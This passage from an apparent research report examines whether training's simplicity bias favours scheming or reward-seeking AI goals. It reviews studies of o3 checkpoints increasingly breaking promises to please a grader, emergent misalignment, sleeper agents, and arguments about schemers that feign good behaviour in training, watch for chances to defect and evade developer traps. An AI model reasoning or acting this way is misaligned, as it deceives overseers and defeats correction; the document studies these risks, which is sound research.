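These equations do not include the description length of a motive. Simplicity could still matter by raising p₀, and a tenfold rise would cut the required number of environments tenfold. In a language model, though, p₀ also depends on how often the training text contains reasoning about tests, examiners and scores. The equations are also based on the assumption that reward-seeking starts with an advantage and carries over better than habits do. But some skills carry over just as well without involving any motive, such as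 checking one's arithmetic, which is useful in a great many environments.

Other work also finds that the starting point matters. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which tendencies that are already common benefit most from training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They point to salient features as one influence on the agents' behaviour in those environments. A feature can be salient because of how the input presents it or what the agent learned earlier, and either would give it an advantage largely unrelated to the length of a goal.

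### Measuring selection directly

Evolutionary biologists separate selection from other causes of change with the *Price equation*. If z measures how strongly an individual has some trait and w is its number of offspring, the change in the average trait is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w Δz]/w̄,

where the bars mark averages. The covariance term is the effect of selection. The other term, called transmission, covers changes between parents and offspring.

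In reinforcement learning, the individuals are a model's attempts at a task, and reward corresponds to number of offspring. Suppose 20% of attempts have some trait, and 60% of those are correct, compared with 50% of the rest. The average reward w is then 0.52, and its covariance with the trait is 0.12 − 0.52 × 0.20 = 0.016. If training weighted attempts only by whether they were correct, the trait's share would rise by 0.016/0.52, from 20% to about 23%. Real training steps are usually much smaller.

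*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this on a language model learning to solve school mathematics problems. A separate network had sorted the model's internal activity into 32,768 features, and the experiment tracked some of them as traits over 20 training steps. To isolate selection, the experimenters held each attempt's trait score fixed as the weights changed. The Price equation accurately accounted for the changes in average scores. Reward depended only on correct answers, so the features rose or fell through their association with success. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but features with the same initial correlation could follow different paths.

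This is a clean demonstration of selection. It says nothing about simplicity, because the experiment didn't compare features by complexity.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a broader framework, *trait selection decomposition*, which breaks the change in how often a trait appears into separate training pressures that researchers can measure. The researchers verified the decomposition on several models and training setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. This prediction has the same form as the toy model's result above, and both concern selection.

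### Reward-seeking in o3

A model's high reward doesn't show whether it was seeking reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes *reward-hacking*, which means getting high reward through actions the designers didn't intend, from *reward-seeking*, which means reasoning about what will score well and acting on it. An AI that steers a boat in endless circles to collect points in a game is reward-hacking, even though it has no concept of reward. A coding model is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking if it considers cheating, decides that a grader would probably notice, and solves the task properly.

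*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell these motives apart. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what its grader rewards behave alike as long as the developers and the grader favour the same behaviour, much as the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking mice do. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model to believe that the developers and the grader favour different things, by fine-tuning them on opposite sets of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values completing the task.

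They applied this to saved versions, or *checkpoints*, from a training run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model can complete its task only by breaking a promise it made to a supervisor. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
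|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint's written reasoning often described choosing what the grader would reward.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader against users, developers or European law rose during training, though its strength varied between evaluations. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the preference between them changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints were simply more influenced by whatever the documents contained.

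To validate the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. A version of the same model that had learned to reward-hack shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

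These results show a motive becoming more influential as training went on, but not that it was simpler than the alternatives. Højmark and colleagues offer selection as an explanation, since tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. The timing fits selection somewhat better than simplicity, because a motive the prior strongly favoured would probably have been prominent early on. But nobody varied the number of environments in the o3 run or measured how complex the motive was, so the experiment can't establish either cause.

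The study also doesn't establish that o3 has one general goal. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, and they measured it mainly in coding. A model could seek reward there and follow different motives in ordinary conversation. OpenAI also notes in its account of the study that a reward-seeker may want the grader's approval only to protect some other objective.

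### A failed replication

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear.

Training did affect how the Olmo models reason about tests. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* tracks how often they mention that they may be under evaluation. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose when the models learned from example answers, fell sharply in a later stage based on preferences between answers, and rose again under RLVR. It roughly doubled between two 32-billion-parameter versions that differed only in about three extra weeks of RLVR. The two findings are compatible because a model can mention a test without changing its behaviour to suit the grader.

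The null result is evidence against the idea that any RLVR run turns a model into a reward-seeker. It is weaker evidence against selection, which predicts a threshold that depends on the variety of the training and the model's initial tendencies. Olmo 3 may have fallen below that threshold, but this is a weak defence because nobody has measured the threshold for either model. A better test would be to train the same model on different numbers of environments while keeping the amount of training fixed. Testing the role of simplicity would also require two motives that earn equal reward throughout training.

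Meinke makes a stronger general claim, writing in December 2026 that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. If this is true of frontier models, something in their training consistently favours reward-seeking, but selection could have that effect even if simplicity played no part.

### When broad misbehaviour is cheaper

The best evidence for simplicity comes from experiments that fine-tune a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice. The model often starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations too. It may praise dictators or recommend dangerous ways to make money. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad advice, and the resulting models gave misaligned answers to as many as 40% of general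 questions.

This is puzzling, because the training examples reward only the narrow behaviour. A model that gives bad medical advice and is otherwise well behaved would fit them just as well. Turner, Soligo and colleagues tried to train such a model in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025). Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't reliably work. They succeeded by adding a penalty that kept the model's answers on other subjects close to the original model's.

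For a given *parameter norm* (the overall size of the change to the weights), the broad solution fitted the bad medical advice better than the narrow one did. Random disturbances to the weights also damaged it less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted towards the broad solution.

These results bear on simplicity because both solutions can produce the behaviour in the training examples, and the researchers measured how large a change to the weights each one needs. A small change is a kind of short description in terms of the network's parameters. Intuitively, the narrow solution needs a larger change because a model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to represent both the bad advice and the restriction to medicine.

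The simplicity of a behaviour depends, however, on what the model already contains. Pretraining on human text probably gives it a representation of harmful or irresponsible characters, which fine-tuning can make more active with a small change. The relevant measure of simplicity resembles the length of a behaviour's description given the pretrained model. A network that starts from random weights has no such representation, so the experiment can't show that broad behaviour would be simpler for it to learn.

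The broad solution is also hard to distinguish from the one that gradient descent reaches fastest, because simplicity and speed of learning favour the same outcome here. If a small change to the weights lowers the error a lot, training tends to make that change early.

A similar broadening can happen in reinforcement learning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found wider misalignment alongside reward hacking in Olmo-7b. Without a measure of how complex a policy of only reward hacking would be, we can't tell from this result whether the wider misbehaviour was the simpler outcome.

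Broad misalignment also falls short of a general goal. A model that praises dictators in one answer and suggests a reckless investment in the next has a consistent character, but the two answers don't obviously serve a common end. The experiments support the claim that training can favour a general disposition over a narrow one. To have a goal in this report's sense, the model would have to behave as though it ranked outcomes, and these answers can be explained without such a ranking.

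### Looking for goals in mazes and Sokoban

If training compressed behaviour into a planner and a goal, the goal might occupy a recognisable part of the network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for such a part in one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to move a mouse through a maze to cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in a 5 by 5 area at the upper right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the upper-right corner, depending on the maze.

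The researchers found 11 channels in the middle of the network that track the position of the cheese. A channel here is a grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. They could often make the mouse go to a different location by writing a high value at the corresponding point in these channels, as though the cheese had moved. Their control was partial and worked less well for some locations than others. The network also contained several overlapping representations of the target.

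This gives some support to the idea of a separate goal, since editing part of the network can change where the mouse goes without changing how it gets around walls. But the edited channels represent where the cheese is. In this report's terms, that is information about the state, whereas R_cheese is the rule that makes the cheese worth reaching. Editing the channels is therefore more like deceiving a cheese-seeker than giving it a new goal. The mouse's pull towards the corner also fits a mixture of context-bound motives better than one general goal.

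Sokoban is a harder test of planning. The player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a marked square, and a careless push can leave a box permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues examined a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planning procedure. From the network's internal activity, they could read which squares the agent was going to cross and which way it was going to push the boxes. Altering that activity made the agent follow a different plan.

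In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism for a network of this type. Some channels store the future pushes in each direction. The connections between them extend a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, one square at a time. If the plan runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, so another route can develop.

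Training without explicit planning can therefore produce something close to a search process, as Hubinger and colleagues had expected. However, the network receives the marked squares as part of its input image, and the rule that boxes belong on them is built into the connections that start plans from those squares. The researchers did not isolate a separate component that scores finished positions. One can describe the network as a planner with a goal, but the boundary between planner and goal comes from the description.

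Planning can be even harder to locate in more open worlds. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained recurrent agents to find food and survive in large, randomly generated arenas. The agents learned to explore systematically, remember several properties of food patches and plan ahead implicitly. The researchers could detect these abilities only with methods borrowed from neuroscience. If an agent is decomposed into a planner and a goal, these abilities all belong to the planner, and an agent could use the same memory and planning to pursue many different goals.

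## What "the simplest goal consistent with training" can mean

Researchers who reason from a simplicity bias to an agent's motives often ask for the simplest goal consistent with training. That phrase has at least five meanings:

1. *The shortest goal* is the reward function with the shortest description in some fixed language.
2. *The shortest pair's goal* is the goal in the planner-goal pair with the shortest combined description.
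3. *The likeliest policy's goal* is the goal that an attribution rule assigns to the single most probable policy.
4. *The goal with the most weight* is the one with the largest total probability, summed over all the policies that pursue it.
5. *The cheapest goal to add* is the one that takes the fewest extra parameters, given the concepts the network already has.

These can pick out different goals for the same agent, and some of them pick out none until one makes further assumptions.

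### An agent that collects coins

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode. A competent agent would therefore earn full reward whether its goal was to get the coin, reach the right end or get reward.

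When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible coin, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

### Ranking goals by their length

Whether "reach the right end" or "get the coin" is shorter depends on whether the language uses coordinates or visible objects, as with the mouse's corner and cheese. The length of "get reward" varies even more. It takes one symbol if the language has a symbol for reward. If the language can describe only what happens in the game, "get reward" has to spell out what earns the reward, which makes it another way of writing "get the coin".

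The length of a goal's description in English is a poor guide to how simple the goal is for a network. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, even though "yellow thing" and "diagonal line" are about equally short in English. So we can use the shortest goal in a given language to predict what an agent will pursue only if we have some reason to think that training favors goals that are short in that language.

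Looking for the shortest pair of planner and goal instead means also considering the degenerate pairs. A planner that ignores its goal and runs right can be paired with any of the three goals, or with a reward of zero, so the comparison again depends only on the length of the goals.

### Ranking goals through policies

The experiments with trained agents give more direct evidence about the most likely policy. If training samples policies roughly in proportion to their probability, the behaviour that most training runs produce is probable. Langosco and colleagues found that agents consistently ran to the right across several training runs with different random starts.

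It is less clear which goal this behaviour serves. The researchers changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. An agent whose goal was to be at the end of the level should have stopped there. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, so "move right" describes the policy better than "reach the right end".

The training method also used a second output, the *critic*, which predicts how much reward is coming. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the visibility of a coin had no discernible effect. An attribution rule based on actions therefore gives "move right", while one based on the critic gives "be next to the wall".

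Under a stricter rule, we might not attribute a goal to a trained agent. *CoinRun* (2023) compares a trained agent with one that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, and that margin could come entirely from learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

The most probable policy's goal can also differ from the goal with the highest total probability. Suppose that after training, one policy that runs right has a probability of 10%, and 30 slightly different policies that seek the coin have 2% each. The most probable policy runs right, but the coin-seeking policies have a combined probability of 60%. The two readings agreed in the five-cell corridor because one policy supplied most of the winning goal's probability. In a large network, every individual policy has a tiny probability, and the most probable one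 may be atypical. A goal's total probability is more useful because it estimates how often a training run will produce an agent with that goal.

The total weight of each group of policies shifts quickly when the coin's position varies in training. Langosco and colleagues' agents were far better at going for the coin when its position was random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level and then collected coins wherever they were placed. Their training also allowed a policy of running to the last fifth of the level and only then looking for a coin, so policies that seek the coin everywhere apparently had more weight. This fits a bias towards general policies, though it could also mean that the general policy is easier to learn.

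Both readings also depend on the amount of data. Elliott and colleagues' learner can favour a simple policy that falls short of full reward and so isn't strictly consistent with training. Marty and colleagues note that with very few examples, it can be rational to memorise them, because no general rule saves enough bits to offset the length of its own description.

The goal "get reward" causes a different problem. The CoinRun agent sees only the screen. If someone secretly changed the game to pay out at the wall, the agent would see the same images and make the same moves whether its goal was the coin or the reward. Only the attribution rule can then separate the two goals. In a language model that reads about its grader, the two goals can lead to different behavior, as in the experiments on o3.

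### Ranking goals by what the network already has

Which goal adds the least complexity depends on the stage of training. A CoinRun network that starts from random weights doesn't need to recognise coins as long as running right works. To acquire the goal "get the coin", it would have to learn a coin detector, whereas "move right" would require almost nothing extra. It also has no concept of reward separate from the sights that predict it.

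A language model has already learned about coins, exits and reward before reinforcement learning starts. Adopting a goal then adds only the complexity of making an existing concept guide the model's actions, which could favour the goal its developers intended. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) conjectures that a pretrained model may correct mistakes in human feedback, because what people meant can be a simpler fit to the feedback than their mistakes are. It cites experiments by Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained on a weaker model's answers corrected some of that model's errors.

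| Meaning | "Get the coin" or "reach the right end" | "Get reward" | What it needs besides a prior over functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest goal | Depends on the language | One symbol, or the same as "get the coin" | A language, and a reason to think training uses it |
| Shortest pair's goal | Undecided; a zero reward may beat both | Undecided | A ban on planners that ignore their goal |
| Likeliest policy's goal | Probably the right end, though "move right" fits better | Same policy as "get the coin" | An attribution rule |
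| Goal with the most weight | The right end, until the coin moves in training | Same policies as "get the coin" | An attribution rule and a list of goals |
| Cheapest goal to add | The right end for a new network, unclear for a pretrained one | Unavailable to a new network, perhaps cheap for a language model | An inventory of the network's concepts, and a goal stored separately |

### The simplicity argument for scheming

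The argument that simplicity favours schemers, which do well in training only as a means to a later goal, is about the cheapest goal to add. It has four premises:

1. Training favours networks that need fewer parameters for what they do.
2. A network stores its goal in such a way that the goal's own length counts.
3. A schemer's goal can be shorter than a non-schemer's.
4. The saving outweighs the other costs of scheming.

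In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger assumes that training has become so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model would then behave identically in training. The first has a complete description of the developers' goal as its own goal. The second has a *pointer*, an instruction to look up what the developers want, using its knowledge of the world, and do that. The third, the schemer, wants something else in the long run and does what the developers want during training so that training won't change its goal.

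Hubinger treats each model as a world model, a search procedure and a goal. All three models need the same understanding of the world and ability to search, so any difference in complexity has to come from the goal. A complete description of the developers' goal gets longer as that goal gets more complicated. A pointer to the goal is shorter but hard to get right. Hubinger compares it to a duckling's rule of following the first thing it sees, which is a very short pointer to its mother but fails if the duckling sees a human first. A pointer that never fails in training has to include more detail about whose wishes count and where to find them.

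The schemer's goal only has to be long-term, so training can choose the simplest such goal, whether that concerns paperclips or stamps. This goal doesn't get more complex as the developers' goal does, so Hubinger concludes that simplicity should favor schemers once the developers' goal is complex enough. The schemer has to know what the developers want, but every model in the comparison knows this. The schemer works out each time that it should act on that knowledge, which takes computation but, Hubinger argues, no extra weights.

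Hubinger doubts that "get reward" is the shortest pointer, because the reward signal could mean a mathematical function or the values in certain transistors, and either is hard to specify in terms of the things a model usually deals with. Redwood Research, by contrast, counts reward as a simple goal. They can disagree because neither has a list of a real model's concepts.

The argument doesn't apply to CoinRun. Its agents have no model of the training process, so they can't scheme, and "get the coin" is already about as short as a goal can be.

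(Hubinger also gives an argument that doesn't need simplicity. It concerns the route that training takes: turning the agent's early, rough goals into long-term ones may be the quickest way to improve its performance.)

### How much a shorter goal saves

Joe Carlsmith examines the argument in his report *Scheming AIs* and prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses, rather than by the length of its algorithm in a language such as Python, partly because this avoids an arbitrary choice of language. Counting parameters also suggests why training might favor simplicity, since parameters that the network doesn't need for one job can do another, which earns more reward.

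He then estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by doing without the concept of honesty. GPT-4 plausibly represents such concepts, and it has something like a trillion parameters. If at most 1% of those parameters go to concepts this complex, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes at most about a million parameters. The schemer could therefore save no more than about a millionth of the network.

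But a schemer still needs the concept of honesty in order to look honest, so it saves only the difference between pointing at one concept and pointing at another. Carlsmith illustrates this with "pleasure" and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a model has both concepts, it isn't obvious why pointing at wabi-sabi as a goal should take more parameters than pointing at pleasure.

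It could be longer if the model kept its concepts in something like a numbered list, with simple ones first. If pleasure were number 15 and wabi-sabi number 125,355, their numbers would take about 4 and 17 bits. A schemer could use any suitable goal near the top of the list, while an honest model would need one particular entry, wherever it happened to be. Carlsmith supposes that the list has 2^50 entries (about 10^15), so a number on it takes at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

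Whether a difference of 50 parameters or bits is small depends on how training rewards simplicity. If the only benefit is that the spare parameters can do something else, saving 50 parameters makes almost no difference. But under a prior that halves a model's probability for each extra bit, a model that is 50 bits simpler is 2^50 times as likely. Hubinger says he doesn't know whether developers would have to overcome a disadvantage of 10 bits or 10,000.

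The free energy formula, F = nG + λ log n, gives a rough idea of how much lost reward would offset such a saving. Suppose the honest model needs 50 more parameters than the schemer, and each must have an exact value. Its LLC is then higher by 25. After a million episodes, this adds 25 × ln(1,000,000), or about 345, to its free energy, which makes it overwhelmingly less probable than the schemer if the two models earn the same reward. But if the schemer earns 0.00035 points less per episode, out of a maximum of 1, the nG term cancels this advantage. With more training, an even smaller shortfall is enough. For such an idealised learner, a saving of this size matters only if scheming loses almost no reward.

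Carlsmith also points out that if training selects strongly for the shortest long-term goal, it should, oddly, produce schemers that want whatever is simplest, such as maximising hydrogen, even if training was all about gold coins. But most accounts of scheming describe a goal with some connection to training. One could reply that concepts which matter in training become easier to point at, but this would favour the developers' goal and reward at least as much as a schemer's goal. A strong preference for short goals would also weaken the motive for scheming, since a model that expects training to keep shortening its goal can't protect that goal by playing along.

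### Counting goals and counting functions

The *counting argument*, which is closely related to the simplicity argument, is that far more goals would lead a model to scheme than to behave well for its own sake, so training is more likely to produce a schemer. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise both arguments in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*.

They show that the same reasoning implies that neural networks can't generalise. One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and nearly all of the functions that fit the 992 examples are wrong almost everywhere else. If all of these functions were equally likely, the network would have failed on new sums, but it didn't. Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted their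 training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data.

Belrose and Pope blame the assumption that the possibilities one counts are equally likely, which gives different answers depending on how one divides them up. This problem is worse for goals than for functions, because a network computes one definite function, while the number of goals on a list depends on who wrote it, as it did for the corridor mouse.

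In his reply, Carlsmith agrees that the counting argument isn't rigorous but thinks it still justifies taking scheming seriously when we know little about what training favours. Suppose Bob went out to eat in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It's reasonable to guess that he chose a Chinese restaurant. That guess is still reasonable if we learn that he also played golf, even though the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Similarly, networks' ability to generalise is evidence against schemers only if the bias that causes it also works against schemers. The obvious candidate is a bias towards simplicity, which might favour schemers.

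Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument, but this is less convincing. By the same reasoning, they argue, simplicity should favour a network that memorises its training data, because it could do something very simple everywhere else, such as always giving the same answer. Carlsmith notes that fitting the training data and then switching to an unrelated rule is not simple. A schemer doesn't obviously make such a switch, because it pursues the same goal throughout.

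Hubinger replies that one should count programs instead of functions. Each program can be the beginning of many endless strings of random bits. A short program fixes only the first few bits and leaves the rest free, so more strings begin with it. A program that learns the rule for addition is much shorter than one that stores the examples along with an answer for every other sum. Counting strings therefore predicts that networks will generalise.

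The same method can favour schemers even when the shortest single goal is an honest one. Suppose the shortest honest goal takes 40 bits, the instruction "pursue some long-term goal" takes 30, and specifying which goal takes another 20. The shortest complete schemer's goal then takes 50 bits, so the honest goal is 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable as that one. But if every continuation of the first 30 bits specifies some long-term goal, all the schemers together have a weight of 2^(−30), which is 1,024 times that of the honest goal.

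Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, makes the same point with an example in words. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and a program that stops after "is" will take whatever random bits come next as its goal. On this view, counting and simplicity describe the same calculation.

The calculation works only if almost any continuation gives a workable goal. But random bits might specify nothing coherent, or something the model can get without scheming. In the same exchange, Belrose also objects that the bit strings describe an idealised computer, and nobody has shown that neural networks resemble it. Hubinger agrees that real networks have other biases, but considers this idealisation a reasonable first approximation.

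The argument can also be applied to networks. If a schemer earns the same reward whatever its long-term goal is, the weights that determine this goal can vary freely, and free weights don't raise the LLC. An honest model would need those weights to have particular values. The argument then depends on whether changing a schemer's goal at random usually produces another schemer or a model that no longer works. An experiment on real networks could in principle answer this, but neither side of the exchange offers a measurement.

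### Whether there is a separate goal to shorten

All of these calculations assume that a model's goal can be changed without changing the rest of the model. Belrose and Pope see no reason for training to produce such a model. They quote Beren Millidge's point that fully separating the goal from the rest is inefficient, because the model has to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case it has to pursue another. A network trained end to end on a task usually does better than one assembled from reusable parts. They think a network learns habits that suit different contexts, and that a goal is a summary of those habits that people may or may not find useful.

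They add that even an explicit objective inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system will do. They imagine a hospital that uses a language model to propose operation plans and a classifier to pick the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Asking for more and more proposals would produce plans that exploit the classifier's quirks, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrators.

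Carlsmith responds that explicit goals do explain behaviour. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there and can represent how the ticket helps. If an AI plans in this way, it is natural to say it has a goal. He accepts that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a weaker sense.

His example supports the existence of goals better than it supports the second premise. A person can want to go to New York even if no part of their brain could be changed to replace "New York" with "Boston" without changing anything else. Evidence from the maze-solving and Sokoban networks was mixed on whether they have such a part.

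If goals and skills develop together, replacing the goal could reduce performance. Carlsmith compares two people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves the work, and the other does it for a payment at the end, which he will spend on making paperclips. The one who loves it would probably stack better, because he has developed tastes and habits that suit the work. Carlsmith calls this argument speculative and gives it little weight.

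### The cost of extra reasoning

Carlsmith describes three kinds of thinking that a schemer has to do and an honest model doesn't. The schemer must work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal. It must keep checking whether the time has come to stop playing along, without falling for traps set by its developers. If it also tries to undermine them while it waits, it has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith thinks the decision to play along may be easy, but the checking could be hard under close monitoring. Thinking about escape too much will make the schemer worse at its task, but if it waits too long, it may help its developers make escape impossible.

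Carlsmith estimates the computation needed just to decide to play along. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and can take fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the decision takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. His upper estimate for the saving from a shorter goal was a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. He therefore thinks that the extra reasoning probably uses a larger share of the network's computation than the shorter goal saves of its parameters.

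The two percentages refer to different resources, so comparing them requires a conversion rate that nobody has measured. A network with idle layers might use them for the extra steps without displacing other computation. A model with a memory wouldn't have to repeat the decision for every input. But if training stored the conclusion "do well in training" in the weights, it would take up parameters much as a goal does, and training might then keep the conclusion and drop the long-term goal that led to it.

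Hubinger agrees that schemers are at a disadvantage on speed, but he doubts that training will favour speed enough to stop them. He cites translation models of different sizes, where the smallest models that could fit the training data almost perfectly did worst on new data. He infers that developers who select for minimal computation will get worse models. But a smaller model also has fewer parameters, which is what Carlsmith means by simple, so the same result could count against the premise that training favours networks that need fewer parameters.

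The extra reasoning may also add complexity. Carlsmith points out that a network might need additional parameters to reason about reward and about when to defect, and Hubinger's comparison leaves these out by giving every model the same search procedure. Belrose and Pope make a related objection about the policy as a whole. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, but a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could get away with defecting. This objection is closer to what researchers have measured, because it concerns the function rather than a goal inside it. It is not decisive, since a small change in the text a model reads can greatly change what the model concludes from it.

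Hubinger cites his *Sleeper Agents* experiments as evidence that training doesn't simply remove deceptive reasoning to save effort. That reasoning disappeared from small models during further training but persisted in large ones. A critic in the same discussion objected that the researchers had deliberately trained the models to behave deceptively. Hubinger conceded that "disprove" had been too strong a word for how the result affected the opposing hypothesis. The experiments provide evidence about whether scheming would survive once it existed, but much less about whether a preference for short goals would create it.

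Carlsmith suspects that both the advantage and the disadvantage are small enough that other details of training could outweigh them, such as how much room a model has to write out its reasoning or how early its developers stop training it.
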